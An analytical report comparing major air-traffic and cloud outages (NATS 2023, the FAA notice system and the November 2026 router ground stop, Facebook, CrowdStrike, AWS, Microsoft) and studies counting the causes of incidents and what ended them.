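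The air traffic managers knew they had to restrict flights well before the stored data ran out, because aircraft that would arrive in British airspace at that point were already taking off. Some people at NATS thought they had nearly four hours before restrictions would be needed. At 11:00 the managers limited traffic to 360 flights an hour across the country. They cut the limit to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00, to match what staff could type.

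Staff gave priority to aircraft about to enter British airspace and exempted 365 flights from the limits when controllers had room for them. NATS examined radar data, flight data and safety reports from 08:32 to 17:00 and found no safety event caused by the failure. About three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated.

The regulator estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, another 95,000 were delayed by over three hours, and at least 300,000 more had shorter delays. The delay figures count delays above the average for the rest of August. The panel could not check these figures against passenger lists because the airlines declined to share them. It put the total cost to airlines and passengers at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for the airlines.

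Travel remained disrupted after the processor was restored. Airlines had cancelled flights without knowing how long the restrictions would last, and by evening they could not use all the available airspace capacity. At 20:30 controllers expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, where about 20 would be normal. Some passengers did not get home until the following weekend. Several smaller airports and airlines had learned of the failure from the news.

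The panel made 34 recommendations, many of them about the treatment of passengers. Those closest to the failure itself asked NATS to:

- keep as much airspace open as possible when automatic processing fails;
- review how it assures itself that suppliers' software works;
- explain which of its systems have differently written backups, and why the others don't;
- warn airlines and airports earlier;
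- keep better strategic control of its programme of changes.

The panel also wanted the whole industry to rehearse major failures regularly. NATS had estimated that about 200 more typists, at £10.75 million a year, could match 80% of the processor's capacity during the seven busiest months, but the panel agreed that this was not worth the money or the extra typing errors.

The panel recommended that the Civil Aviation Authority consider lost airspace capacity as well as safety when it chooses which systems to examine. The regulator had not audited either the 2018 software or the 2021 rewrite because it judged that neither posed much risk to safety. It was right about safety, but it did not consider the effect on the 700,000 passengers.

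NATS and the panel also disagreed about the importance of an overall map of the company's systems. NATS has about 270 systems and said constant changes made it effectively impossible to keep such a map up to date. It called the finding minor, while the panel considered it major. The events of the day support the panel, because the engineers had good documents for the processor and for the switch, but the problem lay between the two.

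NATS first installed filters in the switch to catch similar flight plans, then installed a permanent correction on the night of 18 September. The repair took three weeks, compared with six hours for the mitigation.

### The American notice system, January 2023

Pilots in the United States check a system of official notices before take-off for hazards such as closed runways. That system was down on 11 January 2023, and Billy Nolen, then the FAA's acting head, ordered the first national ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights and delayed more than 9,500, according to figures given at a U.S. Senate committee hearing where Nolen appeared.

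The FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files, as Texas Public Radio recalled in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Some people had feared a cyberattack, but the agency said in January 2023 that the workers had deleted the files by accident while correcting the synchronisation between the live database and a backup.

The American standby database could not help because it was synchronised with the live one. Synchronisation lets a backup take over with nothing missing if the live machine breaks, but it also copies deletions and damaged records almost at once. In Britain the two processors had the same program, whereas the two American databases had the same damaged data, so separately written software would not have helped. The usual protection is an older copy that recent changes have not reached. The FAA later introduced a one-hour delay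 before changes reached a backup. This gives staff some time to notice a mistake, but the backup may lack the last hour's notices when engineers need it.

The FAA has published far less about the engineers' work in this case than NATS did about its own, so the case offers little information on how the engineers diagnosed the fault or spent their time. Radar and radio still worked, so controllers could keep airborne aircraft apart as usual. The danger was that a crew might take off without an important warning, and holding aircraft on the ground removed that danger.

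### A router in Arkansas, November 2026

Radar signals and controllers' radio calls travel between remote sites and control centres over the FAA's telecommunications network, which the contractor L3Harris owns and operates. L3Harris is replacing the network's old copper lines with optical fibre. It is also replacing the routers, the devices that direct messages between parts of a network. The old routers are Cisco models made in 2001, which the FAA said should have been replaced in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026). The new ones come from Juniper Networks, a subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

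On 21 October 2026 an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician tried again on the afternoon of Friday, 13 November. Scripps News reported that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the second attempt to a House committee on 1 December. A fault in the main fibre line, which the technician didn't know about, prevented the router from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off what Bedford called a cascading event on a backup copper line, and a flood of messages spread across the network.

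The flood amounted to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to an FAA update that MeriTalk reported. The older equipment couldn't handle it, and radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic and at several of the facilities that guide aircraft in and out of airports. At times controllers had trouble on both their primary and backup lines, because the problem was in the network that connected them.

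Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said that the instability began at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA issued the ground stop at about 3:54 and lifted it at 8:15, four hours and 21 minutes later, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. The FAA stopped departures within about 20 minutes, while NATS had waited almost two and a half hours to restrict them. NATS had working radar and four hours of stored flight plans, whereas the FAA was losing controllers' ability to see aircraft and talk to them. Bedford testified that the FAA knew only that the network was overloaded at that stage and that lives would be at risk if the network failed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

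The flood seemed to come from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced the router about three weeks before. L3Harris disconnected both sites, and the network became stable. As a precaution, technicians then switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers elsewhere. Officials spent some of the four hours testing the affected systems before they allowed departures.

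Duffy later blamed poor monitoring for part of the trouble. There was a precedent on the same network in 2009, when a replacement router with a wrong setting blocked three-quarters of the network's internet-type routes. Engineers noticed a problem within eight minutes of starting the work but had great difficulty isolating it, according to eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*. Alarms for overloaded processors had not alerted anyone, maintenance was also under way at another site, and the engineers suspected the routers' software.

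About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Controllers and pilots used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that kept working throughout. By 7:05 p.m. the aviation data firm Cirium had counted 827 diversions, including 670 flights that returned to their departure airports. The FAA said that every aircraft landed safely. Essential military, police and life-saving flights continued.

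Estimates of the disruption vary with what people count. The FAA reported about 12,462 cancelled flights for the day, and news reports gave more than 18,000 over three days. Neither figure is limited to cancellations caused by the ground stop. Reports also mention 1.5 million disrupted passengers, which is close to Cirium's estimate of how many people had planned to fly from American airports after 4 p.m. That estimate is not a count of stranded passengers.

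### The dispute over the cause

By early December four explanations were in circulation.

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bedford, for the FAA | A bad installation on a faulty fibre line, which exposed a "dormant vulnerability" in the network's design |
| Duffy | L3Harris configured the router wrongly, and messages went round the network in a loop |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
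| HPE | The new router worked as the installer had configured it |

Duffy told senators on 2 December that the router was sound and that "this was our vendor's error", according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris said it had found the incompatibility despite years of testing and had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change, in a statement quoted by FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. HPE said nobody had asked it to update its software. Both statements could be true if L3Harris meant Cisco, which had not commented.

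These explanations can be reconciled. A faulty line could have made the configuration go wrong that afternoon. A wrong setting or an incompatibility could then have made the router flood the network instead of failing to connect. The age of the other routers could explain why the flood did so much damage. Each party has emphasised a part of this sequence for which somebody else would have to pay. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told reporters that everyone expected a lawsuit and that it was in nobody's interest to say what had really happened.

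The router in Amarillo had been in place for three weeks, but it started flooding the network when the technician activated the one in El Dorado. A single bad installation does not easily explain this, and investigators had not explained it when IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* appeared. If a disturbance at one site can set off a router hundreds of miles away, the two probably share a setting or an incompatibility. The decision to switch off the same function on about 60 other routers is consistent with this. In that case, the technician's persistence only triggered the failure, and more careful installation would leave an underlying fault that another disturbance could trigger.

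The government has also described the failure as proof that the network is too old, and Duffy nearly doubled his request for modernisation money to $50 billion. But the flood started with new equipment, during the kind of upgrade the money would pay for, although age may well explain why the old routers failed.

When a senator asked why the technician was doing the work on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy replied that the department had thought of El Dorado as a remote site with little or no effect on national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control system disruptions*. The FAA generally does maintenance at its major facilities at night and at remote sites by day, but it said it would reconsider this practice. This is an example of what Perrow meant by interactive complexity, since a small radio site could affect 17 control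 centres by a path nobody had planned.

US officials and L3Harris disagree about the FAA's access to the evidence. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports that Duffy said the company had refused to hand over its logs and Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. L3Harris replied that it had given the agency full access and that FAA officials had begun reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November.

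On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to investigate how L3Harris managed the network and audit how the FAA supervised the company. The questions include whether L3Harris broke its contract or submitted false claims, according to UA.News' *US transportation secretary seeks investigation into L3Harris after flight halt*. Duffy conceded that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better.

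Bedford and Duffy testified less than three weeks after the American failure, and an independent inquiry could still change the account of it considerably. The British panel had already dated its final report 31 May 2024 when NATS discovered the check that had disappeared in 2021, so the panel had to add an appendix. The UK Civil Aviation Authority published the report that November, more than 14 months after the British failure.

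### What the failures share, and why they give no rates

In each case the backup hardware worked, but the backup shared something else with the system it was meant to replace. The British processors shared a program, the American databases shared their contents, and the radar and radio lines shared a network. An operator who counts machines can miss these shared dependencies, and would learn more by asking which systems a single bad input, deletion or message could affect.

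A change to the system also contributed to each failure. The contract workers and the router technician were doing maintenance when the failures began. The British change was two years old when the system failed, so undoing recent work would not have removed the fault.

In both failures with a known recovery, engineers isolated the source of the trouble, a message in one case and two sites in the other, before they understood it. The hard part was working out what to isolate. In Britain, a supplier had the necessary knowledge, but nobody had called it. In the United States, a contractor held much of the evidence, and the FAA was still asking for it weeks later.

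Managers cut traffic to what controllers could handle with the remaining equipment and data, so safety never depended on a quick repair. The cuts disrupted travel for many passengers.

These three cases don't show how often such failures happen or what usually causes them, because governments investigate the failures that strand hundreds of thousands of people. NATS recorded two engineering failures that delayed flights in the first ten months of 2023, but the panel's inquiry covered only one. The other, a fault in a local network on 14 June, caused 12,395 minutes of delay. Bedford told Congress that the FAA's network "breaks every day" somewhere, usually without disturbing traffic because a spare takes over. The backup failed in all three cases described here, so they don't show how often backups work.

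The same problem affects judgements about the engineers. Waiting for each level of support to finish before calling the next looks foolish in the British case, but it may be sensible in the many incidents that a Level 1 engineer resolves with a restart. The investigators did not study those incidents. Perrow made the same complaint about accident inquiries.

A single failure gives only a very rough failure rate, even when someone has counted the successes. Officials said that L3Harris had installed the new type of router at least 68 times without trouble before El Dorado. One failure in 69 is 1.4%, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 7.8%. L3Harris expects to convert more than 3,600 routers. Over that many conversions, the interval would allow anything from one more flood to about 280, ignoring any precautions taken since. The count of 69 is also debatable, because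 L3Harris prefers to count thousands of similar upgrades over the years. If those upgrades are the right comparison, the rate is far lower, but one would have to know what caused the flood to tell whether they are.

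## Investigation reports on cloud and enterprise outages

Governments seldom investigate outages at cloud and software companies, so the main record is usually a report by the company whose system failed. These reports can be very detailed, because many of the customers who read them are engineers.

### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours on 4 October 2021. Facebook (2021) reported the next day that the outage began in its backbone, the private fibre-optic network that links its data centres. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to measure the backbone's available capacity, but the command disconnected every data centre. Facebook had a program that checked such commands for mistakes, but a bug stopped it from blocking this one.

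An automatic safeguard then spread the failure. Facebook's smaller sites answer queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), which tells programs where to find a service. A site that can't reach the data centres stops advertising itself to the internet, since it probably has a bad connection and users will do better elsewhere. This works well when one site has a problem, but the whole backbone was down, so every site stopped advertising at once and nobody could find Facebook's DNS servers, even though they were still running.

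The engineers had lost remote access to the data centres, including through the separate network meant for emergencies. Many of their diagnostic tools also depended on DNS. CircleID's *Numerous lessons we can learn from the Facebook outage and its mistakes* (2021) quotes an employee who told NBC News that there was "no internal tooling" and that everyone was "just sort of standing around". Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that some staff couldn't get into their offices because the door system relied on Facebook's network.

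Facebook sent engineers to the data centres to restart the systems. This took time because the company had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to alter, even with physical access. Facebook argued that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage.

The engineers then brought services back gradually, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new failures. They had practised this kind of recovery in drills that shut down a whole region, but they had never rehearsed losing the backbone.

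A repair program that worked over the same network would have lost access too. A program on each router might have done better, and some routers can already undo a change unless an engineer confirms it within a few minutes. It is hard to say whether that would have helped, because Facebook has not published the command or explained the bug in its checking program, and a spokesman had "nothing further to share" when Communications of the ACM asked about the bug.

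### CrowdStrike and Delta, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs in the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a small data file describing attacks for Falcon to detect. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between a new type of detection rule, which had 21 inputs, and the program on customers' machines, which supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the mismatch did no harm. The July file was the first to check that value, which made the program read past the end of the list of inputs and crash. CrowdStrike's validation program had passed the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

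CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it, but this protected only the machines that had not yet loaded it. The others crashed while starting up, usually before they could download the correction, then restarted and crashed again. More than 8 million Windows systems entered this loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Some recovered after repeated restarts. For many others, a person had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file, often after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. At ten minutes each, repairing a million machines this way would take about 167,000 hours.

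CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows machines running Falcon had passed 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and reached about 99% by 29 July. These figures include machines that never crashed. If half had crashed, for example, 97% overall would mean that 94% of the crashed machines were back online.

Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its main American competitors. More than half of its computer systems ran on Windows, and its staff had to repair and restart each affected system by hand. Even with the machines working again, Delta couldn't run its schedule, because cancelled flights had left pilots and cabin crew in the wrong cities and the program that assigns crews to flights couldn't keep up with the changes. Delta told the US securities regulator in August 2024 that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

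TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* distinguishes system availability, meaning that the equipment works, from operational continuity, meaning that the organisation can do its work. Delta regained availability as its servers came back, but its passengers had to wait until the airline knew where its crews were. Repairing the servers faster would therefore have removed only part of the delay. Delta sued CrowdStrike, which blamed the slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems, so neither company is a neutral source on how much of the delay was avoidable.

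### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power from groups of data centres called regions. Its Northern Virginia region began to fail on the night of 19 October 2025, and two different breakdowns followed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes both and gives times in Pacific time.

The first breakdown was in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. The servers that direct traffic to it change constantly, so programs keep its DNS records up to date. A program called the Planner writes plans that list the servers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The sequence that night was as follows, with plan numbers invented for illustration:

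1. Enactor A checked that its plan, number 100, was newer than the one in force. It then began updating the records, but unusually slowly.
2. The Planner kept writing new plans. Enactor B took plan 140 and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor A, still relying on its earlier check, replaced plan 140 with plan 100 at DynamoDB's main address.
4. Enactor B began its routine clean-up and deleted plan 100 because it was so old.
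5. Plan 100 was now the live plan, so deleting it emptied the DNS record.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so the programs that had caused the failure could not reverse it. The race was possible only because AWS ran more than one Enactor, which it did for reliability. Still, AWS could hardly manage DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records without automation.

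From 11:48 p.m., programs could not find DynamoDB. Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had repaired some of the internal tools that the outage had disabled, and by 2:25 they had restored the DNS records by hand.

The second breakdown began as soon as DynamoDB returned. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, has a manager program that must check in with every physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. Virtual machines already running kept working, but EC2 can't start a new one on a server without a lease.

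The manager now tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure, because the manager stayed overloaded even after DynamoDB was working again. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines running the manager, which cleared their queues. The manager had renewed every lease by 5:28 a.m.

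The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines. Until the settings arrived, automatic health checks failed on working equipment. The checks repeatedly removed healthy load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, and put them back. This extra activity slowed the checks and triggered a failover that took more working capacity out of service. Engineers ended the errors at 9:36 a.m. by switching off automatic failover, and turned it back on that afternoon.

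The main disruption lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, and the DNS failure accounted for 2 hours and 37 minutes of it, or 18%. An automatic repair of the DNS record at 2:25 would have left the remaining 82% unchanged, but a repair within a few minutes of the failure might have prevented most of it, because few leases would have expired. AWS responded by switching off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition.

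### Microsoft, November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed around the world on 12 November 2026. Connections to it pass through gateway servers, whose Windows software Microsoft had changed in July. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in that change.

The defect involved a lock, which lets only one task at a time use some shared data. On a server with more processor cores, more tasks can be waiting for the same lock. Microsoft had tested the change on older machines with fewer cores and found no problem, and the change then ran in service for more than three months without trouble. Then three ordinary conditions coincided: some gateway servers were out of service, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the gateway that Exchange used, and North America reached its daily peak.

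| Time (UTC) | Since official start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov, 01:07 | 15:13 before | Teams traffic moves automatically to the Exchange gateway |
| 16:20 | 0:00 | Official start of the outage |
| 17:35 | 1:15 | Exchange traffic begins to collapse |
| 19:20 | 3:00 | Microsoft finds that the problem is lost servers, not a surge in traffic |
| 13 Nov, 07:20 | 15:00 | Engineers start to install the corrected code |
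| 11:20 | 19:00 | Traffic begins to recover |
| 16:10 | 23:50 | Official end of the outage |

The official start and end times come from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarizes Microsoft's final report. The 19:20 finding comes from El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The traffic times come from Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which tracked the outage from outside using data from broadband providers.

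When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent its users to the servers that still worked. Each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic than usual when 14% of servers are unresponsive, and five times the usual traffic when 80% are. More than 80% eventually stopped responding. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but didn't, and Infoblox saw Exchange traffic collapse around the world within about 20 minutes.

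Teams and several other services could switch to a second gateway, but Exchange could not, "for scale reasons", according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

Engineers restarted servers, but waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them. Phones and email programs kept trying to connect, and Infoblox measured up to 68% more attempts and about 73% fewer responses than normal. Microsoft acknowledged that it had not designed its automatic recovery for such a broad failure. Its usual rollback methods couldn't quickly reverse a change that was several months old.

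The engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to service. They did this to large groups of servers at once, sometimes more than half of a region. A server that came back alone would have received several times its normal load, so the size of the groups probably mattered as much as the update.

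Twelve hours, half of the outage, passed between the finding at 19:20 and the first installation of the update. The outage led some British hospitals to cancel operations and some staff to go back to paper records, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, counted more than 7.7 million user reports of problems in 60 hours.

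### The cluster of November 2026

The Microsoft outage and the American ground stop came on consecutive days. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had failures the following Monday, as did Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on Tuesday. The Los Angeles Times published an Associated Press story on the outages as *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Officials said there was "zero" indication of a link between the outages or of an attack. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage.

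JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Apple blamed an internal update, and Marriott blamed an unspecified technical issue. The researcher Rohit Krishnan calculated that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026). The rarity of such a run isn't good evidence of a common cause, because one week in any 13-year period has to be the worst.

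The Associated Press found an indirect link to AI. AI tools are uncovering many more security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to patch them before attackers can use them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, had failed to come back up after urgent patches to PHP, a widely used programming language. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which could include patching.

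The pressure to patch has grown. Microsoft's monthly security release covered 1,235 flaws in November 2026, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). But the NSA outage is the only one in the cluster that an official has attributed to such a patch. Microsoft has not said what its July change was for, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it was also such a patch.

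Hurrying is risky even when each patch is sound, because companies catch many bad changes by releasing them to a few machines first and waiting. One urgent fix at Microsoft took five or six days to reach all its servers. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, drawing on internal memos that Reuters had seen, reports that an executive now wants such fixes deployed worldwide within an hour. An hour leaves little time to notice a fault like CrowdStrike's, though even three months of waiting didn't expose the defect in the Microsoft gateway.

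### What companies leave out

The same memos show how much a technical report can omit about the people involved. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice-president, called the response a "fog of war". Messages were spread across 11 separate chats and numbered more than 11,000, and the diagnostic data were so scattered that the engineers struggled to keep a shared record of what they suspected and had decided. These problems, which became public because Reuters obtained the memos, may explain part of the 12-hour delay.

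Amazon's account has a similar gap. Squirrel Squadron's *We forgot to check*, a commentary on the outage, complains that there are "no people in Amazon's report". AWS wrote that engineers had attempted "multiple mitigation steps" before they restarted the EC2 manager, but did not list the steps or explain why they failed. Readers need such details, which the British inquiry into NATS did provide, to judge whether a program could have done the engineers' job.

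Companies sometimes add detail later. Craig Howard, an AWS engineer, gave a public talk on the failure less than two months after it happened. In Surfing Complexity's *AWS reinvent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, judged the talk the most insightful account of an incident that AWS had released.

A company's explanation of an outage can also change. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reported that Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who first described the November outage in detail, said nearly 14% of gateway capacity was missing because of an "unrelated issue" the day before. Four days later, Microsoft attributed the reduction to planned maintenance, which, unlike an unrelated breakdown, happens when a company chooses. Microsoft maintains that the reduction would have done no harm without the defect.

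Companies also say little about the harm to customers, who may want compensation. AWS apologised to its customers but did not name any or estimate their losses. ThousandEyes' *Outage Analysis* (2025) names Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. The outage also disrupted notifications from incident.io, a company that alerts other firms' on-call engineers. Its report, *Service disruption on October 20, 2025* (2025), explains that it runs on Google's cloud but uses suppliers that depend on AWS. An AWS failure could therefore delay other companies' engineers in responding to it.

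Outsiders can check some of what companies publish. The traffic data confirm the worldwide collapse of Exchange and the flood of retries, but suggest a shorter period of severe disruption than the 23 hours and 50 minutes Microsoft reported. The internal steps can't be checked this way from outside. AWS promises a public report only after events with broad and significant customer impact, so the many faults its automation handles quietly never appear in one.

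AWS admitted that it had no procedure for restoring the EC2 manager, and Microsoft admitted that its automatic recovery was inadequate. These admissions deserve more trust than either company's assurances about its usual reliability, because companies have little reason to invent admissions that make them look unprepared.

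## What counts of many incidents show about causes and remedies

An investigation report explains one failure in detail. To learn what usually goes wrong and what usually restores service, researchers collect many incident records and sort them into categories. They can count only recorded incidents, and their results depend heavily on who wrote and sorted the records.

### Bugs in the code that handles errors

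For *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues randomly sampled 198 failures from the public bug databases of five widely used programs that store or process data across many machines. They read the logs, the developers' discussions and the corrected code, and reproduced 73 of the failures.

Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. In 92% of these, the software detected a non-fatal error but handled it wrongly. The mistake was trivial in 35% of the catastrophic failures. The error handler did nothing or only wrote to a log, shut down the whole cluster in response to a vaguely defined error, or still contained a programmer's note such as "TODO". Simple tests or a careful review would have caught another 23%. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program to find the trivial mistakes and ran it on nine systems, whose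 developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it found.

An error handler is a small automatic recovery mechanism, so this is a warning about self-repair. It doesn't show that handlers usually fail, because users don't report a bug when a handler works. The 92% is 44 of only 48 failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 97%, and 21 of the 48 came from a single database program.

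The study found that 74% of the failures were certain to recur if the program received the right inputs in the right order. An identical standby that receives the same inputs would therefore fail too, as the one at NATS did. Such faults can still be hard to find if the sequence of events that triggers them is rare, and 77% of the failures needed more than one triggering event. The finding may therefore be compatible with the view of Avižienis and colleagues that most remaining faults were elusive, although it seems to contradict it.

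*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019) summarizes a later study by Liu and colleagues of the software bugs behind incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Among the error-handling incidents, programs ignored the error in 35%, overreacted in 35%, and had a bug inside the handler in 30%. The British panel would probably have counted the flight-plan processor, which stopped completely over one plan, among the overreactions. Another 13% of the incidents involved timing, and many of these were races between machines over stored data, like the one that emptied Amazon's DNS record.

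### Why the causes differ from count to count

Sillito and Kutomi (2020) analysed thirty incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from public reports. They found that engineers often didn't understand a system's load limits until the load exceeded them. Thirty incidents are too few for useful percentages, but interviews can recover what engineers knew at the time, which studies that count more incidents usually lack.

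*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known larger count. It classifies 152 high-severity incidents that affected Microsoft Teams between May 2021 and May 2022. Satarin (2023) gives the breakdown in slides of the same title. Code bugs caused 27.0% of the incidents and configuration bugs 12.5%, or 39.5% together. Failures in services that Teams depended on caused 16.4%, infrastructure 15.8%, deployment errors 13.2%, databases or networks 10.5%, and authentication 4.6%.

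More recent counts have produced different results. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers Microsoft's AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. It attributes 27.2% of high-severity incidents to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration and 21.5% to code bugs. For *Understanding IT System Failures*, a bachelor's thesis, Rutkowski (2025) used a language model to sort 7,804 public reports from many companies. Only 2,323 of them described an unplanned incident in enough detail to identify a cause. Code bugs caused 8% of those incidents, while wrong settings and faulty deployments caused 32.3%.

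Part of the disagreement is about labels. If a company releases a program with a bug, one researcher may record a code bug and another a faulty deployment. The disagreement is greatest over human error. Rutkowski's model, which had to assign one main cause to each incident, attributed 0.9% of incidents to human and process errors. In a 2026 survey of data-centre operators, 92% said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Uptime Institute). Cook's objection to single root causes is stronger here than for the leap-year fault.

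The Uptime report also shows that the main cause of outages varies with what people are running. Operators named power as the main cause of 45% of their most recent significant data-centre outages, though only 96 operators answered the question. For IT services as a whole, the most common cause was the network. Among outages that reached the news in 2025, damage to external fibre and cables was the leading cause, at more than twice its long-term average. Software can reroute traffic around a damaged cable if another route exists, but someone still has to repair the cable.

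Detection matters too, because automatic repair can't start until a program detects the failure. Detection clearly worked in only 52% of the Teams incidents, and in 17% there was no monitor or no telemetry for the problem. Most of the incidents without monitors came from code bugs, since it is hard to write an alarm for a mistake that nobody expects. In Microsoft's AI services, people reported 38.3% of incidents before any monitor did, compared with 13.7% in its other services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the AI services and 3.8% elsewhere. They matter more when repair is automatic, because a program that acts on a false alarm changes a system that was working, instead of just taking up an engineer's time.

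### How incidents end

The two Microsoft studies also classified what restored service. The categories are similar enough to set side by side:

| What ended the incident | Teams | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| Infrastructure change, such as adding capacity or moving traffic | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Recovery without intervention | 7.9% | 19.7% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% | 13.0% |
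| Fix made outside the service, for example by a partner | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Ad hoc fix | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Code fix | 7.9% | 7.6% |

Engineers ended only about 8% of incidents by fixing code, although code bugs had caused 27.0% in one study and 21.5% in the other. In Teams, 79% of incidents ended without a code or configuration fix. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, a Microsoft article by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, applies the 79% figure only to incidents caused by code or configuration bugs. In the slides, it is a share of all incidents, which the table supports.

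O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* recommends keeping standard actions ready because an engineer can use them without fully understanding the outage. The closest examples in these data are rollbacks and infrastructure changes, which ended 43.5% of the Teams incidents and 27.3% of those in the AI services. Restarting or rebuilding a component ended only 3.1% of the AI-service incidents, although first responders at NATS often succeed with a restart. The Teams and AI-service studies both selected high-severity incidents, and a fault that a quick restart fixes seldom becomes that severe.

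Ad hoc fixes and code fixes are the most likely to require engineers to learn something new. Together they ended about 20% of the Teams incidents and 30% of those in the AI services. Chen and colleagues describe ad hoc fixes as steps that engineers improvise to relieve the symptoms, sometimes without knowing the root cause. In one case, a malicious user had bypassed a limit on request size, so engineers blocked the user and switched on a check that enforced the limit.

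Neither percentage shows how many incidents a program could resolve, because the studies record the action that ended an incident but not the work of choosing it. Rolling back a recent change takes a few minutes, but an engineer may need hours to work out which change to undo. Blocking an abusive user is improvised but may be obvious. The size of the ad hoc category also varies between samples. Chen and colleagues put it at 54.7% for a sample of Microsoft's other cloud services, nearly five times the figure for Teams. Differences between the services may explain some of that gap, but differences in how the studies sorted incidents probably explain a good deal too. At most, these counts show that a standard action ended between a quarter and a half of the serious incidents in two samples from one company. They don't show what share needed new understanding.

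In about 30% of the Teams incidents, engineers already knew the cause, but poor documentation, slow deployment or manual work slowed them down. A complex root cause slowed the response in 7.2%. A program that only carried out known steps faster could therefore have helped in many incidents. However, the reason for any delay was unclear in another 27.6%, so complex causes could have delayed as many as 35%. The engineers seldom asked for automatic repair, which accounted for 6.6% of the lessons in their reports. When they suggested automating something, it was most often testing. They were writing in 2021 and 2022, before AI operations agents were a realistic option.

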